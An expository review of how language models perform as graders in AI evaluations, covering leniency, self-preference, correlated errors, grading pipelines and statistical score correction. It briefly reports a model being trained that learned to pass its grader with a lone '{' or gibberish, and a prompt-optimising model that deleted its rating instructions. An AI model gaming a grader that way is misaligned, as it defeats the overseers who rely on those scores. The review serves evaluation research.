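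The wording of the prompt hardly affected the graders' accuracy, but it changed the balance between false accepts and false rejects. False accepts made up 81.3% of mistakes with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the most detailed one. A grader of average accuracy makes 21 mistakes on 600 answers. With the shortest prompt, about 17 of these would be false accepts and 4 false rejects, which would raise the score by about 2 points. With the most detailed prompt, the split would be about 11 to 10, so the mistakes would nearly cancel.

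The choice of model mattered more. On the 124 answers where the graders agreed almost unanimously, the three OpenAI models' mistakes were all false rejects, while Gemini 3.7 Flash's were all false accepts. Two graders that differed only in the model disagreed on 4.1% of all answers, but on 36.5% of the 47 ambiguous ones.

Reasoning effort did not change accuracy or leniency. Comparing an answer with a key may take too little thought for extra effort to matter, so the result is weak evidence about grading without a key.

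The order of two answers can also affect which one a grader chooses. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping the order reversed 32% of the verdicts of a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and 14.7% of those of the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7. Evaluators therefore often run each pair in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie.

### Simple and elaborate instructions

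*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, tested whether four more elaborate methods gave better grades than a plain prompt containing the rubric. In one, a language model first rewrote the rubric in more detail. In two others, the grader judged criteria separately and software combined the results. In the last, a program searched for the prompt wording that gave the lowest error on synthetic examples.

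Five models used numerical scales to grade work from four benchmarks. The researchers measured how far each grade was from the experts' grade, as a percentage of the scale. The table gives the average error for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

| Work to grade | Plain rubric | Rewritten rubric | Separate criteria | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 13.4% | 13.1% | 13.6% | 20.2% |
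| Responses to harmful requests | 9.8% | 43.6% | 23.5% | 46.9% |
| Long biology answers | 12.0% | 12.9% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| Logs of agents on a biology task | 3.8% | 13.3% | 8.6% | 18.8% |

The plain rubric is never clearly worse than the optimised prompts and is sometimes far better. Dev and colleagues suggest the optimised prompts fitted the synthetic examples too closely. Some of the worst results may come from faults in the set-up. On the agent logs, four of the five models had exactly the same error with the optimised prompt, which suggests they were returning identical grades.

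Checking each criterion separately did seem to help a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose error on the biology answers fell from 26.3% to 15.5%. The study is therefore compatible with the advice of Dietz and colleagues to split complex judgements into steps, but it suggests testing whether splitting helps before adopting it.

In RAND's headline result, the plain rubric cut errors by 9 to 25 points relative to weak automated baselines, one of them a specialised grader built on a much older model. A small comparison with people is more informative. On the essays, GPT-4.1's error was 3 points lower than that of three non-experts. On the biology answers, it was 1.5 points lower than that of three people with at most introductory college biology, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model cost less than a thousandth as much as the human graders.

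### Short answers with a reference

Model graders work best when the answer is short and the prompt contains a correct answer key. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade short answers to maths, trivia and reading questions. Two people checked the grader by independently labelling 400 responses, half of them correct, without seeing its verdicts.

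The two people agreed with each other on 97.5% of the responses (kappa 0.95). The model grader agreed with one of them on 98.8% (kappa 0.97) and with the other on 96.2% (kappa 0.93). The model therefore matches answers to a key about as well as people do. Because the people used the same key as the model, the test would not reveal errors in the key.

Older models did worse on a similar task. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 language models and two string-matching rules as graders of trivia answers. Even graders that agreed with people more than 90% of the time could give a tested model a score that differed from the human score by more than 10 points. Many of the models sometimes marked an answer wrong when it matched the reference word for word.

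### Grading without a good reference

If the prompt contains no reference answer, the grader must work out for itself whether the response is right. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *No Free Labels*. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions, and experts labelled each of the 1,200 responses three times, failing any response with an error anywhere in it. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses on which the experts reached no clear verdict.

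Five of the models then graded the responses with no reference answer, with their own answer as the reference, or with a human-written one. The table shows each grader's agreement (kappa) with the experts. Questions are "solved" if the grader had answered them correctly itself and "failed" if it had got them wrong.

| Grader | Solved: none | Solved: own | Solved: human | Failed: none | Failed: own | Failed: human |
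|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a human-written reference, the graders did little better than chance on questions they had answered incorrectly themselves. Their own answers could not serve as references because those answers were wrong. A human-written reference raised every grader's score to at least 0.56, so even the small Qwen model with a reference could outperform GPT-4o without one.

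The solved and failed columns are harder to compare with each other because kappa depends on how many responses are correct, which differs between the two sets of questions. This is probably part of the reason GPT-4o with a human reference has a higher kappa on the questions it failed.

The reference answer has to be correct, but a person does not have to write it. On the questions GPT-4o had solved, the five graders averaged a kappa of 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers after a person had confirmed them. They averaged 0.46 with no reference and only 0.21 with references that people had altered to be wrong, mainly because they rejected correct responses that contradicted the reference. References taken from unrelated questions did not lower agreement in this way (0.50). A plausible but wrong reference is therefore worse than none, and such references are not rare. Krumdick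 and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 reference answers in the existing benchmark, all written by GPT-4, were wrong or had invalid reasoning.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would fail fewer of the questions. But evaluators of frontier models choose questions that those models often fail, so the problem is likely to recur with harder questions. Better references are also slow to produce, since each finance question and its answer took about an hour to write and verify.

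### The lean towards acceptance

Some tasks have no single correct answer. Jain and colleagues studied one such task, in which a model writes feedback to help a high-school student fix a faulty Python program. Many different comments could be useful, and a comment can identify the right fault but suggest the wrong fix. Experts labelled the feedback from six models on 366 programs, and 14 models graded the same feedback.

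Most of the graders passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their agreement with the experts still looked respectable, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. The table shows the effect of this mix on three graders.

| Grader | Valid feedback passed | Invalid feedback caught | Agreement with experts | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
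| Passes everything | 100% | 0% | 92.5% | 0 |
| Typical model grader | 96% | 25% | 90.7% | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 53.5% | 81.5% | 0.37 |

Raw agreement ranks the three graders in the reverse order of their usefulness for comparing models. The grader that never reads the feedback comes first, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which catches the most bad feedback, comes last. Jain and colleagues describe Gemini 2.5 Pro as a struggling grader because it rejects so much valid feedback, but it is the best of the three at telling two models apart. If one model's feedback is valid 95% of the time and another's 85%, the typical grader's verdicts give rates of about 95% and 93%, which shrinks a 10-point difference to about 2.

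Other studies also find that model graders wrongly accept more often than they wrongly reject. In *OSReward* (2026), model graders judged whether an AI agent had completed a task on a computer. Two-thirds of their errors were acceptances of an incomplete task, and this was the most common error for every grader. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small models, false accepts made up 60% to 65% of the errors of the three best graders. People can even get some model graders to approve worthless answers.

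Not all model graders are lenient. *OSReward* also identifies a smaller group of strict graders, including GPT-5.2, that catch more failures but reject more successes. A good reference answer can also make a grader err toward rejection. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model graded answers to legal questions using the official answer as a reference. Of all the answers, 10.8% were false rejects and 0.9% were false accepts, so a model that people scored at 72.0% would get 62.1% from the grader. The grader tended to fail answers that were true but less specific than the official one, while people accepted them. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the score from a model grader is too high.

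### Do graders prefer their own answers?

Every grader in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, ranked its own answer higher than a panel of outside models did. Graders favoured answers from other models in their family by about as much. Showing graders who had written each answer made the effect about 8% smaller, so hiding the names does little to prevent it.

A language model used as a grader may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks with objectively correct answers and found that much of the self-preference of strong models is legitimate in this sense. Harmful self-preference, in which a grader prefers its own worse answer, persists mainly where the grader is bad at the task.

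Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that even harmful self-preference, where a grader prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one, mostly has another cause. A model that can't solve a question may also be unable to tell which of two answers is right, whoever wrote them. To test this, they had graders choose between their own wrong answer and another model's correct one, then replaced the grader's answer with a third model's wrong answer to the same question.

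On MMLU questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5% of being the better answer, and it gave other models' wrong answers almost exactly the same probability. Llama 3.3 70B did favour its own wrong answers, giving them 65.4% on average, compared with about 42% for other models' wrong answers. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after using other models' wrong answers as a control.

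The medical study and this one can both be right, because the medical study compares different graders on the same answer, while Roytburg and colleagues compare how the same grader judges different authors. A model that has learned a false claim about a drug will tend to write the claim and also to accept it from anyone else. Outside graders that detect the error will rank the model's answer lower than the model does. The medical study would count that gap as self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues would not, because the model accepts the claim whoever wrote it.

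A grader that shares the tested model's mistakes will accept them. Hiding which model wrote the answer doesn't prevent this, but giving the grader a correct reference answer helps. In *No Free Labels*, graders wrongly accepted their own answers more often than other models' answers, and a human-written reference reduced both the errors and the gap. Chauhan and colleagues, whose grader had a reference, found no sign that it favoured its own answers. Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning before the verdict helps. Chen and colleagues report that long reasoning reduces harmful self-preference, but in a controlled test, Roytburg and colleagues found that it helped some models and made the Qwen models worse.

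Self-preference is also easy to confuse with general leniency. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, Gemini 3.7 Flash graded very leniently, but all the answers came from another Gemini model. The data therefore can't show whether Gemini 3.7 Flash favours its own family or is too lenient with every model. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends a statistical model with separate terms for the grader's overall leniency, the tested model's quality, and any extra credit that a particular grader gives a particular model. Estimating the last term requires several graders and several tested models.

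### Nine graders, about two votes

Taking a majority vote of several models to make up for one unreliable grader works well only if the models make different mistakes, as with human graders. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "A man is performing" follows from "A man is playing the guitar on stage". Kohli used 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people, and treated the majority label as correct. For each pair of graders, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which is 1 if the two err on exactly the same items and 0 if one grader's errors give no information about the other's.

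With k graders and an average correlation r, the number of effective votes is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nine graders count as nine independent votes if the average correlation between them, r, is 0, and as one vote if r is 1. Here r was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Adding more graders of the same kind would barely help, because the total cannot exceed 1/r, or about 2.6 votes.

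All nine graders were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a simulated panel with the same error rates but independent votes. On two similar datasets and a test of comparing answers, the best single grader beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. But an evaluator needs labelled data to identify the best grader, so a panel can still be a reasonable choice when there is no such data.

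Choosing models from different companies did not solve the problem, because their errors were almost as similar as those of models from the same company. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Asking the models to reason first made their errors more alike, reducing the panel to 1.94 effective votes. Weighting the votes by each grader's accuracy hardly helped either.

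Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, which exaggerates the difficulty because some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings that a minority of people also chose. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine graders still amounted to only 2.67 votes.

Language models also make the same errors as each other in other grading tasks. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares one grader's 12 most confident errors with three other models' verdicts on the same cases. The other models repeated the error in 32 of 36 verdicts. If the models made errors independently, about 10 repeats would be expected.

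Jain and colleagues found that most of their 14 graders accepted too many outputs, so they rejected any output that at least four graders marked invalid. This caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% under a majority vote, and passed 95.5% of the valid feedback. More than two-thirds of the invalid feedback still passed, and they needed human labels to choose the threshold of four.

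Disagreement within a panel helps identify verdicts that are more likely to be wrong, even when the majority verdict is not much better than a single grader's. In Kohli's main test, the panel was right on 90.9% of the items where all nine graders gave the same label, and on 63.1% of the rest. An evaluator could send the items that split the panel to a person, but about one in eleven of the unanimous verdicts would still be wrong.

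## Pipelines that combine software, models and people

Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, and model graders often err by accepting wrong ones. People can settle many of the cases that neither can grade reliably, but they are slow and expensive. Evaluators therefore combine graders in pipelines, most of which use one or more of five designs.

| Design | How an output gets its verdict | Effect on errors | Cost |
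|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | A second grader sees only what the first rejected, and can pass it | Fewer false rejects, more false accepts | The second grader runs only on rejected outputs |
| Double lock | Both graders must accept | Fewer false accepts, more false rejects | The second grader runs only on accepted outputs |
| Vote | The majority of several graders decides | Fewer errors of both kinds, if the graders are mostly right and make different mistakes | Every grader runs on every output |
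| Escalation | A machine decides the cases it seems sure of, and people decide the rest | The machine's confident errors remain | People read the uncertain cases |
| Spot checks | A machine decides everything, and people regrade a sample | Errors remain, but the evaluator can estimate how many | People read a fixed sample |

### The arithmetic of a cascade

Suppose a rule-based checker grades every output and a model grader then regrades whatever the checker rejected. Let a be the checker's false accept rate (the share of wrong outputs it passes) and α its false reject rate (the share of correct outputs it fails). Let b and β be the same two rates for the model grader.

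A wrong output passes if the checker accepts it, which has probability a. It also passes if the checker rejects it, with probability 1 − a, and the model grader then accepts it, with probability b. A correct output fails only if both graders reject it. If their errors are independent,

false accepts = a + (1 − a) × b

false rejects = α × β

The table shows the result for a = 0.01, α = 0.14, b = 0.10 and β = 0.20. "Total error" is the share of all outputs that get the wrong verdict.

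| | Checker alone | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| False rejects | 14% | 2.8% |
| False accepts | 1% | 10.9% |
| Total error, tested model right 80% of the time | 11.4% | 4.4% |
| Total error, tested model right 20% of the time | 3.6% | 9.3% |
| Score of the 80% model | 69.0% | 79.9% |
| Score of the 20% model | 18.0% | 28.2% |

For the stronger model, the cascade's total error is 0.8 × 2.8% + 0.2 × 10.9%, or 4.4%. The model grader accepts correct outputs that would otherwise be rejected, but it also passes some wrong ones, so it helps more with the stronger model, which produces more correct outputs than the weaker one. With these error rates, adding the model grader reduces total error only if the tested model is right more than about 47% of the time.

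The cascade hardly improves comparisons between models. It raises Youden's J only from 0.85 to 0.86, so the true gap of 60 points between these two models is measured as 51 points with the checker alone and 52 with the cascade. The stronger model's measured score of 79.9% is close to its true accuracy only because its false accepts and false rejects happen to cancel.

The cascade also takes more compute to run on weak models, because the model grader has to grade every output the checker rejects. The checker rejects 31% of the stronger model's outputs and 82% of the weaker one's.

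A double lock built from the same two graders has the opposite effect. False accepts fall to a × b, or 0.1%, but false rejects rise to α + (1 − α) × β, or about 31%. The drop in false accepts doesn't justify the extra false rejects here, because the checker already catches nearly all wrong outputs. A double lock makes more sense when each grader looks for a different kind of fault.

### When both graders miss the same answers

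The checker's and the model grader's errors are rarely independent, because a complicated answer that the rules can't handle is often hard for a model grader too. The formula for false rejects still works if β is the model grader's false reject rate on the correct answers that the checker has already rejected. That rate can be much higher than the grader's overall false reject rate.

The study of maths checkers by Huang and colleagues shows how much overlapping errors can raise the share of correct answers that a cascade rejects. On the DeepScaleR problems, the Hugging Face checker rejected 6.5% of correct answers and the model Qwen2.5-7B rejected 6.2%. If their errors had been independent, a cascade of the two would have rejected about 0.4%. It rejected 2.6%, because the model also rejected 41% of the correct answers that the checker had rejected.

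At worst, the model grader repeats all of the checker's false rejects, which would then stay at 14% in the worked example. Shared errors on wrong outputs reduce false accepts, but at best only from 10.9% to 10%. Correlated errors can therefore remove all of a cascade's benefit while leaving most of the false accepts it adds. They also weaken a double lock, whose false accepts could rise from 0.1% to 1%, no better than the checker alone.

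Huang and colleagues also tested a cascade that used a much smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, after the same checker. Average recall across the four collections of problems rose from 92.9% to 95.7%, and average precision stayed just above 98%. On the hardest collection, Skywork-OR1, precision fell from 98.8% to 95.4%, so the share of passed answers that were wrong nearly quadrupled.

The small model by itself had an average recall of only 76%, partly because it overthought easy cases. Letting the rules accept those cases first avoided the problem.

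A wrong answer that the model grader accepts will pass a cascade however strict the rules are. This matters most when developers use the verdicts to train a model, because training rewards any answer that passes. In one of Huang and colleagues' training runs, the model being trained learned to pass by outputting a single "{" or a string of gibberish.

*StudyBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad-style problems, uses only its rules for training and adds the model grader for its leaderboard. In one run, the rules accepted 739 of 6,720 answers and the model grader accepted another 1,753, raising the pass rate from 11% to 37%. Because most of the passes came from the model grader, its false accepts need to be checked. If it passed all the correct answers that the rules had not accepted, but also 10% of the wrong ones, about 470 of the 1,753 would be wrong.

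### Choosing which rejections to review

A cascade doesn't have to send every rejected answer to the model. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) graded 997 answers to maths problems with both a strict symbolic checker and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 accepted 127 answers that the checker rejected, and rejected only one that the checker accepted.

One of the researchers reviewed a sample of 40 of these disagreements without seeing either verdict, and could settle 34. The review was only partly blind, because GPT-5.5 had accepted and the checker had rejected every answer in the sample. The researchers estimate that the checker or the answer key was wrong in about 68% of the 127 disagreements, and GPT-5.5 was wrong in 32%.

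The checker's reason for rejecting an answer turned out to be a good guide to which grader was right.

| Why the checker rejected the answer | Disagreements | Settled in the sample | Checker or key at fault | GPT-5.5 at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It could not interpret the answer | 75 | 22 | 21 | 1 |
| It found no boxed answer | 35 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| It judged the answer different from the key | 17 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

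In all eight cases where GPT-5.5 wrongly accepted an output with no boxed answer, the output had stopped in the middle of its reasoning, and GPT-5.5 gave it credit for the work so far. If the evaluator sent GPT-5.5 only the answers that the checker could not interpret, scaling up from the sample suggests that GPT-5.5 would accept about 72 of the 87 answers that deserved credit and about 3 of the 40 that did not. The sample is small, so an evaluator should test the rule on new answers before relying on it.

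The researchers kept the strict checker for their own results. They were comparing different amounts of help with each problem, and a grader that credits unfinished work would favour whichever amount led to long partial solutions.

### What a vote can and cannot fix

The number of votes an output needs to pass can matter more than the number of graders. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools for detecting made-up citations, looked up each reference in three sources and compared three ways of combining the results.

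| A reference fails if | Made-up references caught | Genuine references failed | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any source lacks it | 83.5% | 72.9% | 0.11 |
| Fewer than half of the sources confirm it | 41.7% | 20.1% | 0.22 |
| All three sources lack it | 25.1% | 4.9% | 0.20 |

No voting rule did well, because many genuine references were missing from at least one source. Changing the rule to catch more made-up references mostly meant failing more genuine ones. A tool that also looked for contradictions caught many more of the made-up references (82.0%) while failing only 5.1% of the genuine ones.

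Language models on a panel can also make the same errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels for online shops, and their errors overlapped so much that the 21 combinations were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation between errors was 0.53 for graders from the same family of models and 0.34 for graders from different families, so adding a new family to the panel helped more than adding a new prompt. The panel still beat each of its members, whereas Kohli's panel of nine graders barely matched its best member on the main task.

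### Sending uncertain cases to people

Escalation depends on knowing which verdicts are doubtful, and a model's stated confidence can be a very poor guide. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra predict how 500 weighted three-sided dice would land, from descriptions of varying detail. Its average confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information, and 15 when the description let it predict the results almost perfectly. Escalating the cases with the lowest confidence worked no better than choosing cases at random.

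In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) used human labels to decide when to trust a model grader. The graders chose the better of two summaries, and a grader's confidence was the level of agreement among several simulated annotators, each prompted with examples of one person's choices. The method starts with a very strict confidence threshold and lowers it in steps. At each step, it uses 500 human-labelled cases to calculate a cautious upper estimate of how often people would disagree with the verdicts above the threshold. It stops before that estimate exceeds the evaluator's limit.

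The method met its target of at most 10% disagreement in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. It gave a verdict on only 55.7% of the summaries and left the rest for people. Trusting GPT-4 whenever it gave its choice a probability of at least 90% covered 89.6% of the summaries, but met the target in only 42% of the splits. The method's guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones, so an evaluator who tests a new model may need new labels.

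Some cases are uncertain because experts disagree, and another expert label will not settle them. Lail tried to estimate which cases the grader was uncertain about for lack of information, and to escalate only those. On sentence pairs labelled by 100 people each, this removed 83% more error than escalating by total uncertainty, for the same number of new labels. However, simply choosing the cases with the fewest existing labels worked about as well.

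Evaluators can also escalate from a cheap grader to a more expensive one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested this with fast classifiers that passed their least confident cases to a language model. On most of the nine datasets, escalation matched the best language model at less than half the cost. But when the fallback was an inexpensive language model, escalation improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single grader, even with ideal thresholds. The language models repeated nearly all of one classifier's most confident errors, which escalation never sends for review.

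### How much a spot check can show

A random spot check covers confident verdicts as well as doubtful ones. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents' memory, two people labelled each of 300 answers from GPT-5.2, and a third settled disagreements. The model grader was right on 278 of them (92.67%). Given sampling error alone, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 89% to 95%. All the answers came from one model, so the check doesn't show whether the grader is as accurate on other models' answers.

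If a check finds no errors in n cases, the true error rate is probably below 3/n, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the "rule of three". Three hundred clean cases therefore suggest an error rate below 1%, but only if the people doing the check would have noticed an error.

Researchers can also use a spot check to decide whether to use a grader. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) used one to choose a model for identifying lies in dialogues. Each candidate had to reach a kappa of 0.70 against human labels, with people rejecting at most 15% of its "lie" verdicts, on two sets of 30 items. People labelled the second set only after the researchers had fixed the grading prompt, so nobody could tune the prompt to it. Only GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 qualified. One verdict in a 30-item set changes raw agreement by more than 3 percentage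 points, so a check this small can screen out bad graders but can't reliably rank good ones.

Adding many machine verdicts does not make up for having few human labels if the machine passes too many wrong answers. *The RAT* (2026) concluded this after adding GPT-4o-mini verdicts to 200 human-labelled samples.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI used software, models and people to audit SWE-Bench Pro, the coding benchmark it had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. The graders judged the benchmark's tasks rather than a model's answers, and a task failed if it was broken. On the 731 public tasks, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

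An automated filter first examined each task's instructions, tests and attempted solutions by models, and flagged 286 tasks as potentially broken. OpenAI then reviewed these in two separate ways.

AI agents investigated each flagged task several times. They had access to the project's code and could run the tests and study how models had failed. A researcher read their summaries and made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

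Five experienced software engineers also reviewed each flagged task. They formed an opinion from the task description, the tests and the reference solution before looking at the automated analysis. OpenAI sent disagreements and doubtful cases for further review. The engineers found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

This order reduces anchoring, but the engineers saw the analysis before assigning their labels, so it could still have swayed them, as happened to people in the experiment by Agudo and colleagues. Recording the engineers' first opinions would have shown how often the analysis changed their minds. They clearly did not just copy the agents, though, since they found more broken tasks than the agents did.

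The two reviews also differed on what was wrong. The engineers' categories overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases, and the engineers more often gave a task several labels. The reviews differed most on low-coverage tests, which let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose these tests as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks) and the agents for 4.1% (about 30).

OpenAI concludes that the agents were conservative and missed some problems. The engineers may also have been too harsh on some tasks, since the agents could search nearby code for details missing from the task description. The audit does not show which explanation matters more. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two figures.

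Both figures probably understate the number of broken tasks, because a task counted as broken only if the filter flagged it and a review confirmed it. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter did not flag. The filter may have been especially likely to miss tasks with low-coverage tests, since it relied partly on records of failed attempts and such tests let wrong answers pass.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit posted on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, suggests that such tests are common. It covered 100 randomly chosen tasks and listed lenient tests among the most common faults. One task requires that users can register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address. In another, the tests were written for a faulty version of the code, so a correct solution fails. The audit relied on Claude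 for much of its analysis, so its findings need checking too, but OpenAI's larger audit supports its main conclusion.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The best model scored 80.3%, so even if it solved every sound task, it must also have passed at least 56 of the tasks that the agents' review found broken, or at least 105 of those that the engineers found broken.

### Who has the last word

In a cascade, a model's verdict can override the software's. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues instead that a mechanical rejection should override a model's approval, and never the reverse. The better choice depends on what the software checks. A failed string match is only weak evidence that an answer is wrong, but a log showing that a customer-service agent skipped a required identity check is strong evidence, and a model's approval should not override it.

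*CXBench* (2026), which tests customer-service agents in regulated industries, counts an agent as successful only if it reaches the right outcome and the way it got there passes both a rule check and a model grader's review. If the model grader reports a violation but still gives an overall pass, the software changes the verdict to a fail and records the change.

Responsibility for a grade is hardest to trace where one component passes its output to another. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a prototype in which one model rated code from 1 to 5 and another repeatedly rewrote the rating instructions, keeping whichever version scored best. The second model deleted the instructions. The grader then replied in prose with no ratings, and the software filled in a 3 for every quality. Each part worked as designed, but the final ratings were not based on any judgement of the code.

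Naming a person as the final decision-maker helps only if that person examines the evidence. With spot checks, nobody has read most of the outputs, so the evaluator can vouch for the procedure but not for an individual verdict. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, the researcher relied on the agents' summaries and could miss anything they left out. The engineers read the tasks and tests themselves and could defend each verdict, but this took 1,430 reviews, five for each of the 286 flagged tasks.

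## Correcting a score for the grader's errors

Every pipeline lets some errors through, but an evaluator can correct the score without finding each one. If the evaluator knows how often the pipeline accepts wrong outputs and rejects correct ones, a short formula turns the reported score into an estimate of the true accuracy. The formula works for any grader, regardless of how it reaches its verdicts.

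### The formula and its inverse

Suppose a model is right on a share θ of tasks. Some passes are correct outputs that the grader accepts, and the rest are wrong outputs that it accepts by mistake, so

expected score = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms in θ gives

expected score = J × θ + (1 − specificity)

where J is Youden's J, or sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A model that is never right still scores 1 − specificity, and each extra point of true accuracy adds only J points to the score. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, J is 0.6, and true accuracies of 40% and 60% produce scores of 54% and 66%.

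Solving for θ reverses the distortion:

estimated accuracy = (score + specificity − 1) / J

A score of 54% becomes (0.54 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or 40%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and statisticians call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator. The formula fails if J, the denominator, is 0, because every model then gets the same score regardless of its accuracy.

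*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares human and AI reviews of scientific papers, applied this correction. GPT-5.4 judged whether reviewers had made the same criticism, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. For pairs of AI reviewers, the raw rate of similar criticisms was about 20%, and the correction changed it by less than a percentage point because false accepts and false rejects nearly cancel at that rate. For pairs that included a human, the raw rates were about 5% to 8%, and the formula lowers 5% to about 2%. If one pair in 50 is truly similar, most of the pairs that the grader marks as similar are false accepts, even with a specificity of 96.8%.

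### How many calibration items it takes

Evaluators rarely know a grader's error rates exactly. They estimate them from a calibration set, in which each output has both a human label and the grader's verdict. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected score as

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the reported score from n verdicts, and θ is the corrected accuracy. The evaluator estimates the specificity q₀ from m₀ wrong outputs and the sensitivity q₁ from m₁ correct ones. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance on each side.

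The term with n is the sampling noise in the score, and more machine verdicts can make it as small as needed. The term with m₀ comes from uncertainty about specificity. Its weight is (1 − θ)² because specificity affects only wrong outputs, which a strong model seldom produces. The term with m₁ comes from uncertainty about sensitivity, and its weight is θ² because sensitivity affects only correct outputs. Only more human labels can shrink these two terms. Dividing by J² increases all three terms, nearly threefold when J is 0.6.

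In an example from Lee and colleagues, a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 gives a model a score of 30%. With about 200 calibration items, the 95% interval for the corrected accuracy is less than 10 points wide. The example is unusually favourable because this grader would give 30% to a model that is never right, so the corrected accuracy is 0 and the interval can't extend below it. If the model is right half the time, the formula gives an interval about 18 points wide for 200 items split equally between correct and wrong outputs. Narrowing it to 10 points would take about 640 items.

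Splitting the calibration items equally between correct and incorrect outputs is often inefficient. For a model that is right 90% of the time, uncertainty about sensitivity matters far more than uncertainty about specificity, so most of the items should be correct outputs. But as Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, nobody knows which outputs are correct before labelling them. Lee and colleagues suggest using a pilot with about ten items of each kind to guide the choice of the rest.

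In simulations with 1,000 verdicts and 200 calibration items, intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The corrected intervals were also reliable on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two anonymous models' replies. But they were between 18 and 27 points wide, too wide to tell most competing models apart.

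### Prediction-powered inference

The evaluator could also use the 200 human labels to estimate the model's accuracy directly. For a model that is right half the time, the interval would be about 14 points wide, compared with 18 points for the Rogan–Gladen estimator even with unlimited machine verdicts. The Rogan–Gladen interval is wider because the method uses the labels only to estimate the grader's error rates, then divides by J, which magnifies the noise.

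Prediction-powered inference uses both kinds of information. It takes four steps:

1. The grader marks all the outputs.
2. People label a random sample of them.
3. On that sample, the evaluator subtracts the human pass rate from the grader's pass rate to find how far the grader overshoots.
4. The evaluator subtracts the overshoot from the grader's pass rate on the remaining outputs.

Suppose people pass 62% of the sample and the grader passes 67% of it, so the grader overshoots by 5 points. If the grader passes 66% of the remaining outputs, subtracting those 5 points gives an estimate of 61%. The evaluator needs to know only the net effect of the grader's errors, not its sensitivity or specificity.

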